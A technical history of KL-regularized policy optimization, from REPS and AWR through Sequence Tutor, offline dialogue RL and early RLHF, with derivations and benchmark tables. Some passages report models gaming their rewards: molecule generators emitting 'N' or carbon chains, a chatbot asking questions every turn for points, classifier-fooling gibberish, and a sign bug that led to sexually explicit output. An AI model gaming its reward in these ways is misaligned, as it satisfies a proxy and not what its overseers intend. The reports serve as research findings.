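Doubling all the rewards does not change the REPS solution for a bound of 0.323, but it raises the temperature to 2. With a penalty fixed at β = 1, the same doubling is equivalent to halving β and nearly triples the policy's divergence, to 0.915. A bound therefore suits a robot whose rewards are in arbitrary units. A fixed penalty is simpler to optimize, but its strength depends on the size of the rewards.

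When there are many states, REPS also differs in limiting the divergence of states and actions together. Its bound covers changes in where the robot goes as well as how it acts there. In the language problem, the prompts come from a fixed distribution, so only the answers can diverge. A single β for all prompts then corresponds to one bound on the answers' average divergence across prompts, and the divergence for an individual prompt may be above or below that bound.

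### Benchmarks and table tennis

Peters and colleagues first tested REPS on three small problems with two actions per state. In one, an agent moving along a chain of five states receives no reward until the end, where it receives 10, while returning to the start gives an immediate reward of 2. Another joins two such chains, with final rewards of 10 and 5. The best policy is obvious to a person, but methods that improve a policy gradually tend to move toward the small immediate reward.

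"Relative Entropy Policy Search" compared REPS with an ordinary policy gradient and a natural policy gradient, both tuned for performance, and averaged the results over 150 runs from the same random starting policies. REPS learned fastest on all three problems, followed by the natural gradient. It also learned faster than SARSA, a standard value-learning algorithm, on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. These results are good evidence for the update on small problems, but they provide little evidence about systems with many more possible actions.

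The table-tennis experiment was harder. A simulated robot had a large collection of ready-made strokes, and REPS trained the component that chose and blended them for each incoming ball. The robot earned a reward of 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24 percent of the time, REPS could settle too early at about 39 percent. With a better starting policy, it reached up to about 59 percent. This sensitivity is to be expected, because REPS works by reweighting what the robot already does. The conference paper reports only simulated play, but Peters, Mülling and Altun announced an application in which a real robot learned to return balls in a July 2010 poster abstract, *Reinforcement Learning by Relative Entropy Policy Search*.

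The 2010 conference paper also compares REPS with reward-weighted regression and calls their relation "not yet fully understood". Reward-weighted regression minimizes the divergence of the new trajectory distribution p from the old distribution q multiplied by the reward, while REPS maximizes reward within a KL bound. The update equations come out very similar. For a positive weight u, the definition of KL divergence gives

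$$\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau)}{u(\tau)\,q(\tau)} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \sum_\tau p(\tau) \log u(\tau),$$

where τ now stands for a trajectory. If u is the untransformed reward, minimizing this expression favours a high average log-reward. If $u = \exp(r/\eta)$, it is the KL-regularized objective divided by −η, and the two methods solve the same problem at each step. The exponential weights of 2007 were already of this form, and Peters was an author of both papers.

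## Weighted regression in deep reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2020

Reward-weighted regression could train linear robot controllers but performed poorly with neural networks. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) made the method competitive with the leading algorithms of the time by changing the weights and reusing old data. Their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), trains a network by supervised learning on actions that earlier versions of the policy tried, and weights each action by the exponential of its advantage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Gerhard Neumann and Jan Peters had used such weights a decade earlier in a different algorithm. Unlike the 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression, the AWR paper derives its weights from an explicit limit on KL divergence.

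### The constrained problem

Let μ be the policy that collected the data. The return R(s,a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following μ. V(s) is the average return in state s under μ, and the advantage is $A(s,a) = R(s,a) - V(s)$.

AWR looks for a policy π that improves on μ as much as possible. If G denotes a policy's expected total reward, the improvement is

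$$G(\pi) - G(\mu) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, A(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often π visits state s, with later visits discounted. The identity holds because an action's advantage is its reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. Along a trajectory the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the total reward that π earns minus the value of the starting state, which is what μ would have earned on average.

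The formula is hard to optimize because $d_\pi$ depends on the policy being sought. Peng and colleagues therefore replace it with $d_\mu$, the visits of the policy that collected the data. This approximation is good only while π stays close to μ, so they impose a limit:

$$\sum_s d_\mu(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Attaching a multiplier β to the limit gives the Lagrangian

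$$\sum_s d_\mu(s) \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, A(s,a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big) \Big] + \beta\varepsilon.$$

The bracket is the KL-regularized objective for a single state, with the advantage as the reward and μ as the reference policy. Its optimum is the exponentiated-reward policy:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \mu(a|s)\, \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\, \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

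In principle, β should change until the divergence meets the limit ε, as in REPS. Peng and colleagues found that a constant β worked well enough and used 0.05 in all their experiments.

### Fitting a network to the optimum

The formula defines π* only through μ and the advantages, and a robot needs a network $\pi_\theta$ that outputs actions directly. AWR chooses the network's parameters θ to minimize the KL divergence from the optimum to the network, which projects π* onto the set of policies that the network can represent. For one state,

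$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi^*(a|s) \log \pi^*(a|s) - \sum_a \pi^*(a|s) \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Only the last term depends on θ. Substituting the formula for π* turns it into an average over actions drawn from μ:

$$-\sum_a \mu(a|s)\, \frac{\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)}\, \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The recorded actions are already samples from μ, so training needs no new ones and never has to evaluate the probability μ(a|s). After leaving out Z(s), Peng and colleagues arrive at the AWR loss,

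$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[ \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data. This is a weighted log-likelihood. If the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, minimizing the loss amounts to weighted least squares on the recorded actions, hence "regression".

Projecting in the opposite direction, by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, amounts to maximizing the KL-regularized objective directly, and Z(s) drops out exactly. But it requires knowing the value of μ(a|s) and averaging over the network's own actions, which may not appear in the data. RLHF with PPO uses this projection, which is practical for language because the reference model gives a probability for any answer and the reward model gives a score.

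### What happens to the partition function

In the derivation of AWR, Z(s) disappears between two lines without comment. It is a constant for any single state, but it differs from state to state. Without it, the loss is equivalent to

$$\sum_s d_\mu(s)\, Z(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big),$$

so each state counts Z(s) times as much as it should. A policy that could fit every state separately would still reach π*. A network shares its parameters among states and will fit the states with a large Z(s) more closely, at the expense of the others. Since the average advantage under μ is zero, Z(s) is at least 1, and it grows as the advantages in a state become more spread out.

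The baseline V(s) reduces the distortion caused by leaving out Z(s). With raw returns, every weight in a state would be multiplied by $\exp(V(s)/\beta)$, and states with high average returns would dominate training even if the choice of action didn't matter there. Peng and colleagues say the baseline comes from maximizing improvement instead of total reward. But the two objectives differ only by the constant G(μ), so they have the same optimum. The baseline affects the policy update only because AWR omits Z(s), since dividing by the correct Z(s) would cancel any baseline.

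Replacing the baseline V(s) with $\beta \log \sum_a \mu(a|s)\exp(R(s,a)/\beta)$ would make the partition function equal to 1 in every state. But dividing all the weights in a training batch by their total only rescales the loss and leaves the imbalance between states unchanged.

*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same kind of weights, tested whether restoring Z(s) would help by training a simulated five-fingered hand with and without an estimate of it. Without the estimate, the hand succeeded in 98 percent of attempts at turning a pen, 95 percent at opening a door and 54 percent at moving an object. With the estimate, the rates fell to 84, 0 and 0 percent.

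Nair and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate did more harm than the correction did good. They add that preserving the proportions of states in the stored data exactly has little value, because these already differ from the proportions the new policy will visit. Their test does not show conclusively whether the correct Z(s) would help, because they estimated it from ten actions drawn from the current policy, while their own formula for the optimum calls for an average over the actions in the stored data. The poor results could come from the small sample or from this mismatch.

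### Four actions in two states

Suppose the data contain two states with two actions each, μ chose both actions equally often, and β = 0.05. The average return is 1.00 in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2.

| State and action | Return | Advantage | exp(A/β) | Capped at 20 | Divided by Z(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | 1.10 | +0.10 | 7.389 | 7.389 | 1.964 |
| 1, second | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.036 |
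| 2, first | 0.50 | +0.20 | 54.598 | 20.000 | 1.999 |
| 2, second | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The partition function Z(s) is the average of the weights in each state, 3.762 in state 1 and 27.308 in state 2. The optimal policy chooses the first action with probability 0.982 in state 1 and 0.9997 in state 2. Dividing the weights by Z(s) gives the two states equal influence on the network. Without the division, state 2 has 88 percent of the total weight.

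Raw returns would produce a far greater imbalance in the other direction. The better action in state 1 would have a weight of $e^{22}$, about 3.6 billion. State 2 would have only about six millionths of the total weight, even though the choice of action matters more there. Replacing the average baselines of 1.00 and 0.30 with 1.066 and 0.465 would reproduce the last column exactly.

The cap of 20 is the one Peng and colleagues used. Without it, a few very large weights can make the gradients explode. An advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of about 22,000, so the network would learn almost nothing else from a training batch containing such an action. Capping the weight at 20 is equivalent to capping the advantage at β log 20, which is 0.15 at this temperature. AWR's target is therefore the optimum for a reward with a ceiling, and two actions above the ceiling count equally even if one is much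 better. In the example, the cap lowers the target probability of the better action in state 2 only from 0.9997 to 0.9991, but it reduces that state's share of the total weight to 73 percent.

Exponential weighting also gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. An action whose true advantage is zero should have a weight of 1, but if its observed return is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below average, its average weight at a temperature of 0.05 is 3.76. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this type, which arises because they use one observed return instead of an average over several past policies, but they report that the estimate worked in their experiments.

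### AWR's results

AWR alternates between collecting data and fitting two networks. In each round, the current policy acts for about 2,000 steps, which go into a replay buffer that holds the latest 50,000. One network learns to predict the average return V(s), and the policy network then minimizes the weighted loss. Because the buffer contains data from several recent policies, the reference policy μ is a mixture of them, and the baseline is an average of their value functions.

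Peng and colleagues compared AWR with six algorithms on OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) learn only from data that the latest policy collected. DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse older data and rely on a Q-function, a network that predicts the return of each action. The sixth algorithm was reward-weighted regression (RWR). The final scores are averages over five training runs.

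| Task | TRPO | PPO | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2901 | 1161 | 72 | 4285 | 5909 | 181 | 5067 |
| HalfCheetah | 3302 | 4920 | 10563 | 4309 | 9297 | 1400 | 9136 |
| Hopper | 1880 | 1391 | 855 | 935 | 2769 | 605 | 3405 |
| Humanoid | 552 | 695 | 4382 | 81 | 8048 | 509 | 4996 |
| LunarLander | 104 | 121 | – | – | – | 185 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 2765 | 2617 | 401 | 4212 | 5805 | 406 | 5813 |

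AWR had the highest average on three of the six tasks, although its lead over SAC on Walker2d is negligible compared with the variation between runs. SAC was well ahead on Humanoid, the hardest task, and SAC and TD3 generally needed less data than AWR. With only five runs per task, small differences mean little, but the gap between AWR and RWR is large on every task except LunarLander.

Removing parts of the algorithm showed that the baseline and the replay buffer accounted for most of this gain. Buffer size also affected how quickly the reference policy could change. Small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made learning steadier but slower because they kept old data for longer.

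Peng and colleagues then trained AWR on fixed datasets of a million steps, without collecting more data. It matched or exceeded the policies that had produced the data and performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two algorithms designed for this setting. Because the dataset is fixed, the reference policy is too, as in later work on language models. Here AWR is ordinary imitation learning, except that actions with higher advantages get more weight.

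### Reference policy and temperature in MPO and AWAC

MPO, a deep-learning algorithm of the same type, preceded AWR. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), which adapted the approach of REPS to neural networks. MPO uses the current policy as its reference and replaces that reference after every round, as reward-weighted regression does.

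MPO also follows REPS in computing its temperature from a KL limit. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the limit at ε = 0.1 and find the temperature η that minimizes

$$g(\eta) = \eta\varepsilon + \eta \sum_s d(s) \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

where d(s) is the distribution of states in the stored data and Q(s,a) is the predicted return. This resembles the REPS dual, but it limits only the change in the action probabilities and keeps the distribution of states fixed.

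The inner sum is the partition function for state s. MPO can estimate it because it samples several new actions from the current policy in each stored state and scores them with the Q-function, without trying them in the environment. It then normalizes the weights within each state. AWR uses observed returns, and when states are continuous, its buffer rarely contains two actions for exactly the same state.

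AWAC (advantage weighted actor critic) again uses the replay buffer as the reference. Nair and colleagues designed it for robots that start with recorded demonstrations and then improve through practice. Earlier methods for recorded data usually trained a separate model to imitate the buffer and used that model's probabilities in the KL constraint. In a test on HalfCheetah, this model became less accurate as new data arrived, and the robot improved slowly. AWAC avoids this problem by using AWR's projection, which needs samples from the reference policy but not their probabilities.

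Adjusting the temperature to meet a KL limit would require the reference policy's probabilities, which AWAC doesn't have, so Nair and colleagues set it by hand, at 0.3 for the robotic hands and 1.0 for the standard benchmarks. AWAC differs from AWR mainly in estimating the advantage for the current policy with a Q-function, whereas AWR uses the returns of the past policies in the buffer.

| Method | Reference policy | Temperature | Partition function |
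|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Current policy | Computed from a KL limit of 0.1 | Estimated in each state |
| AWR | Mixture of policies in the buffer | Fixed at 0.05 | Dropped |
| AWAC | All recorded data, old and new | Fixed at 0.3 or 1.0 | Dropped |

### One family of algorithms

Theorists had recognized the common structure before either MPO or AWR appeared. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, wrote reinforcement learning as a choice of long-run state and action frequencies, subject to the same flow constraint as in REPS. The goal is a high average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference. If the penalty is the KL divergence of states and actions together, the solution is the REPS update. If it covers only the actions chosen in each state, the solution is

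$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, \exp\!\big(A^*(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

The value function behind this advantage is different from AWR's average return. It satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(s,a) - \rho + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')}{\beta} \Big),$$

where ρ is the maximum of the penalized objective. With $A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, the partition function comes out as $\exp(\rho/\beta)$ in every state. Using this value function as the baseline would make it safe to drop Z(s), because a factor that is the same everywhere cannot favour one state over another.

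Neu and colleagues classified existing algorithms by whether they replace the reference between rounds. REPS, TRPO and dynamic policy programming replace it with the latest policy, which makes them exact or approximate versions of mirror descent, a general optimization method. A second group, which includes the policy-gradient algorithm A3C, keeps a uniform reference and gradually lowers the temperature.

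Neu and colleagues used this classification to show that an idealized TRPO is identical to a 2009 algorithm already known to converge to the best policy, a stronger guarantee than TRPO's developers had given. The proof uses the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. As Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out, TRPO itself uses the divergence of the old policy from the new one, for which the exponential formula is not the exact solution. The two divergences are nearly equal when the steps are small.

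Neu and colleagues also tested a fixed temperature with a fixed uniform reference in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200. This was the only combination with which the agent never found the path to the largest reward. They concluded that fixing both is a bad choice, which is reasonable if the aim is to maximize reward and the reference contains no useful information. RLHF fixes both on purpose because its reference is a language model that already writes well. The framework has remained in use. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same type of penalty to study how closely the regularized problem approximates the original one.

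### From reward to policy

AWR, MPO and AWAC all estimate returns or advantages from environment rewards, convert the estimates into exponential weights and use those weights to fit a policy. None of them uses the formula to calculate a reward from a policy.

The equation for doing so does appear in an appendix to the MPO paper. Abdolmaleki and colleagues state that, for the optimal regularized policy q* and its value function V, the following holds for every action and not just on average:

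$$V(s) = r(s,a) - \alpha \log \frac{q^*(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where π is the reference policy, α is the temperature and γ is the discount factor. Moving the other terms to the left side gives the reward. For a single decision there is no next state, V(s) equals α log Z(s), and the result is the inversion on which DPO depends:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{q^*(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} + \alpha \log Z(s).$$

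As in REPS, the reward was already an input, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues had no reason to rearrange the equation.

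## KL penalties on sequence models, 2016 to 2022

Models that produce text or music usually start with maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of the recorded output for each input. For a translation model, this treats every other output as equally wrong, whether it has one misplaced word or is nonsense. Reinforcement learning can reward nearly correct outputs, but it has to sample from a model that changes during training, and its gradient estimates are noisy. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, avoided both problems by drawing training examples from the exponentiated-reward distribution.

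### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

Let y* be the correct output for an input x. Norouzi and colleagues define the reward r(y, y*) as minus the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate y from y*. Their target distribution is

$$q(y|y^*) = \frac{1}{Z(y^*)} \exp\!\big(r(y,y^*)/\tau\big).$$

This is the exponentiated-reward policy with a uniform reference and τ in place of β. It maximizes expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, which Norouzi and colleagues prove by rewriting that objective as a KL divergence. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), trains a model $p_\theta$ to minimize

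$$-\sum_y q(y|y^*) \log p_\theta(y|x),$$

summed over the training data. Apart from a constant, this loss is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, with the target first. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$ instead. As τ falls to zero, q puts all its probability on y*, and RAML becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

AWR later used the same direction of KL divergence, but it had to reweight actions from older policies. RAML can sample from its target directly because the reward depends only on the distance from a known answer. It first chooses a number of edits $e$, with probability proportional to $\exp(-e/\tau)$ times the approximate number of sentences at that distance, and then picks a random sentence at that distance. Summing these weighted counts over all $e$ gives the partition function. Neither the sampling method nor the sum works for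 a reward model trained on human judgments.

On TIMIT, a standard set of recorded English sentences, RAML at temperature τ = 0.9 lowered the error rate in recognizing speech sounds from 22.18 to 19.89 percent, averaged over four runs. At that temperature, nearly every training target contained deliberate errors. The gain in English-to-French translation was smaller. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at the best temperature.

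The paper's theoretical analysis includes a version of the inversion. Norouzi and colleagues write the model as $p_\theta(y|x) \propto \exp(s(y)/\tau)$ to compare the two directions of KL divergence. Solving for s gives $\tau \log p_\theta(y|x)$ plus a constant. This s is the reward that would make the current model optimal. They show that the gap between the two divergences depends only on variances of $s - r$. Adding a constant to s leaves these variances unchanged, just as adding one to every reward leaves Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged. But s appears only in the analysis, because r was known throughout training.

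### Sequence Tutor

RAML needs a correct answer to alter, and in melody writing there isn't one. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, point out that finding high-reward outputs is the whole problem in such a domain. Their method, published at a 2017 conference, starts with a neural network trained on real melodies to predict the next note. A frozen copy of this network, p, serves as the reference policy, or "prior", while a second copy, π, learns from rewards. The objective is

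$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

Multiplying by c gives the KL-regularized objective with β = c. Jaques and colleagues call this approach KL control and cite Todorov among its originators. They describe their work as the first to apply such methods to a pretrained sequence model.

The action a is the next token (here a note), and the state s is the sequence so far. Written token by token, the objective gives each token a reward of $r/c + \log p - \log \pi$. Let $\Psi(s,a)$ be the value of adding token a, counting its own reward, its log-probability under the prior and everything that follows. If s' is the sequence after a has been added, the best policy satisfies

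$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a|s) + \log \sum_{a'} \exp \Psi(s',a'), \qquad \pi^*(a|s) \propto \exp \Psi(s,a).$$

Ψ-learning trains a network to predict Ψ by moving its output toward the right-hand side of the first equation, computed from stored sequences and a slowly updated copy of the network. It is Q-learning with a log-sum of exponentials in place of the maximum over next actions. G-learning separates out the prior by setting $\Psi = \log p + G$, which gives

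$$G(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log \sum_{a'} p(a'|s') \exp G(s',a'), \qquad \pi^*(a|s) \propto p(a|s) \exp G(s,a).$$

Ψ-learning and G-learning both came from control research, but they used different priors. Konrad Rawlik and colleagues introduced Ψ-learning in 2012 with the previous round's policy as the prior, and Roy Fox and colleagues introduced G-learning in 2015 with a uniform prior. Sequence Tutor used a fixed pretrained model as the prior, as RLHF and DPO later did.

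The token-level rule implies the closed form for whole sequences. Let $V(s) = \log \sum_a p(a|s)\exp G(s,a)$, with V = 0 after the last token. Then the rule becomes

$$\pi^*(a|s) = p(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + V(s') - V(s)\Big).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sequence cancels every V except the first. The result is $p(y)\exp(r(y)/c)$ divided by the exponential of the starting value, so that exponential is the partition function. The derivation in Sequence Tutor stops at the token-level rule.

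In training, Jaques and colleagues also multiplied future values by a discount factor, 0.5 for melodies and 0.95 for molecules. At 0.5, a reward ten notes away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. With a discount the values no longer cancel, so they were not training their networks toward exactly this distribution.

They also tried a simpler method, ordinary Q-learning with a reward of $r/c + \log p$. This reward leaves out the $-\log\pi$ term, so the optimal policy always chooses the single best note. To get varied melodies, they sampled notes from a softmax over the trained network's Q-values.

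### Melodies and molecules

For the melody experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained the original network on 30,000 songs and based the rewards on rules from a composition textbook. They set c = 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| Measure | Pretrained | Q-learning with log p | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
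| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the key's home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

The size of each reward explains part of the pattern. The reward function deducted 100 points per note for excessive repetition, which almost disappeared. It added only 3 points, at the end of the melody, for a unique highest or lowest note, and unique highest notes became rarer.

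A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from real songs. The pretrained model gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as for notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions. All three methods that used the pretrained model as a prior scored higher.

In 192 paired comparisons, online listeners rated melodies from all three methods above those of the pretrained model. They also preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, but had no significant preference between Q-learning and Ψ-learning. The study did not include melodies from the network trained only on rules, so it is not evidence that listeners valued the penalty.

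G-learning's weak results are surprising because its exact solution is the same as Ψ-learning's. Jaques and colleagues suggest that directly mixing in the prior preserved the pretrained model's tendency to repeat notes. But the prior has the same weight in the exact Ψ-learning policy, so the difference must come from how well the two networks learned.

The second experiment generated molecules as strings of characters. The reward favoured valid strings, ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. The network soon scored well by producing the single character "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for both. After training with Ψ-learning, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 percent. One drug measure, based on how a molecule divides between water and octanol, rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the penalty for difficult synthesis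 fell. The other drug measure dropped from 0.678 to 0.417 because the new molecules were simpler. The prior did not prevent this, since it already gave carbon a high probability.

### Human signals in dialogue

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab applied the same objective to chatbots. They put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and trained new chatbots on this fixed collection, with no further conversations until testing.

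When Q-learning uses fixed data, the network's value estimates are least reliable for replies that rarely occur in the data, and taking the maximum tends to select replies whose values it has overestimated. Choosing among 20,000 words at each step gives this error many chances to occur. A penalty for departing from a pretrained language model steers the chatbot toward ordinary language, for which the data give better estimates.

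The reward came mostly from people's reactions. A separate model predicted which of 64 emojis matched the user's reply, and a weighted sum of the predictions measured how positive the reply was. Another term rewarded conversations whose most positive moment came after the most negative one. Three more rewarded the number of words in the user's reply, occurrences of "ha", and the length of the conversation, with more credit for later turns. The last two rewarded the chatbot for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions. Jaques and colleagues weighted the seven terms nearly equally, between 0.12 and 0.16.

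Paid testers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The three versions with KL control scored a total of 13.98 to 14.67 out of 35, compared with 10.58 to 11.91 for the three without it. The chatbot trained with ordinary Q-learning exploited the points for questions by asking one every turn and making each reply as long as possible, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?". The lowest-scoring method took its candidate words from the pretrained model but applied no KL penalty in training.

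KL control improved reinforcement learning but did not clearly improve on the original language model. The reward was a rough substitute for quality, and although the new chatbots drew more positive reactions than the original model, testers did not rate them higher.

The website also let users vote individual replies up or down. Training on these votes alone gave a total score of 13.00, compared with 15.40 for training on positive sentiment. Jaques and colleagues concluded that explicit feedback was too rare and burdensome and that implicit signals would scale better. The votes also did not suit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires two answers to the same message.

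Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the approach in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* with 45,179 exchanges, after removing profanity and invalid messages. Both dialogue papers give the optimal policy token by token as $\exp\Psi^*$, without the normalizing term in Sequence Tutor.

### The penalty enters RLHF

Two months after the first dialogue paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) combined a KL penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons. It used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and credited the penalty to Sequence Tutor and the 2019 dialogue work. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), from a separate line of research on distributional methods, also cites Sequence Tutor.

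For each prompt, labelers chose the best of four answers sampled from the language model. If $y_b$ is the chosen answer, the reward model minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The printed formula lacks the minus sign. With that sign restored and two answers instead of four, it is the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, so Ziegler and colleagues normalized them to have mean 0 and variance 1 over answers from the original model.

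The policy π starts as a copy of the original model ρ, and PPO then trains π on two million sampled answers. Each answer's penalized reward, R(x,y), is the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio of π to ρ, as in later RLHF systems.

PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its latest version, while the log-ratio term keeps the policy near ρ throughout training. This term lowers the reward for answers that have become more probable than they were under ρ and raises it for those that have become less probable.

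Under the optimal policy, these adjustments exactly offset the differences in reward. In the earlier three-output example with β = 1, the penalized rewards are 0, 1 and 2 under the reference policy, but all three are 1.027, or β log Z, under the optimal policy. Setting the RLHF reward R(x,y) equal to β log Z(x) and solving for r gives the inversion, which is the equation behind DPO.

Runs with the same β could end at very different KL divergences. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising β by up to 2 percent per step when the divergence was too high and lowering β when the divergence was too low. Their targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for vivid description. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. REPS also starts from a limit on divergence.

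With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for description. Summarization was less successful, because even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. The penalty could not correct this because the reward was based on those flawed judgments.

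Comparisons between pairs of answers came a year later. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model on

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. They then trained the policy using PPO and the same penalized reward, with a model already trained on human summaries as the reference. The reward model scored only finished summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model about ten times as large.

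This pipeline contained everything that DPO later took as given: preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss and a KL penalty toward a fixed language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended RLHF from summarization to a wide range of user requests, using human rankings of outputs. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues later called the RLHF procedure "complex and often unstable" and claimed, among other advantages, that DPO needs no sampling from the language model during training.

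### Reasons for the penalty

Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty in Sequence Tutor mainly because hand-written rewards are incomplete. The rules of melody leave out most of what makes music pleasant, so the model has to keep what it learned from real songs. They also wanted varied outputs. In the dialogue papers, the concern about overrated replies became the main reason for the penalty.

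Ziegler and colleagues say that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues describe the same first two functions, and say that the entropy bonus encourages exploration and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

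The entropy bonus is only half of the penalty. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \rho(y|x)\big],$$

where H is the entropy. The first term rewards variety of any kind, and the second rewards text that the original model finds probable.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of removing the $\log p$ term by training a model to produce text that an automatic classifier would rate as positive. With no penalty, the model repeated "These These These sound flowed instantly easily". With only an entropy bonus, its output was more varied but still gibberish. The classifier rated both as 99.97 percent likely to be positive, so its scores were plainly meaningless for such text. The Q-learning variant of Sequence Tutor kept $\log p$ and left out the entropy term, and listeners liked its melodies as much as those from Ψ-learning.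 Although that variant regained some variety through random sampling afterwards, the two experiments together suggest that the pretrained model's log-probability accounts for most of the KL penalty's benefit.

A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally produce incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model wrote fluent text with the worst possible ratings. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexual content, so the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

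### The optimum as a yardstick

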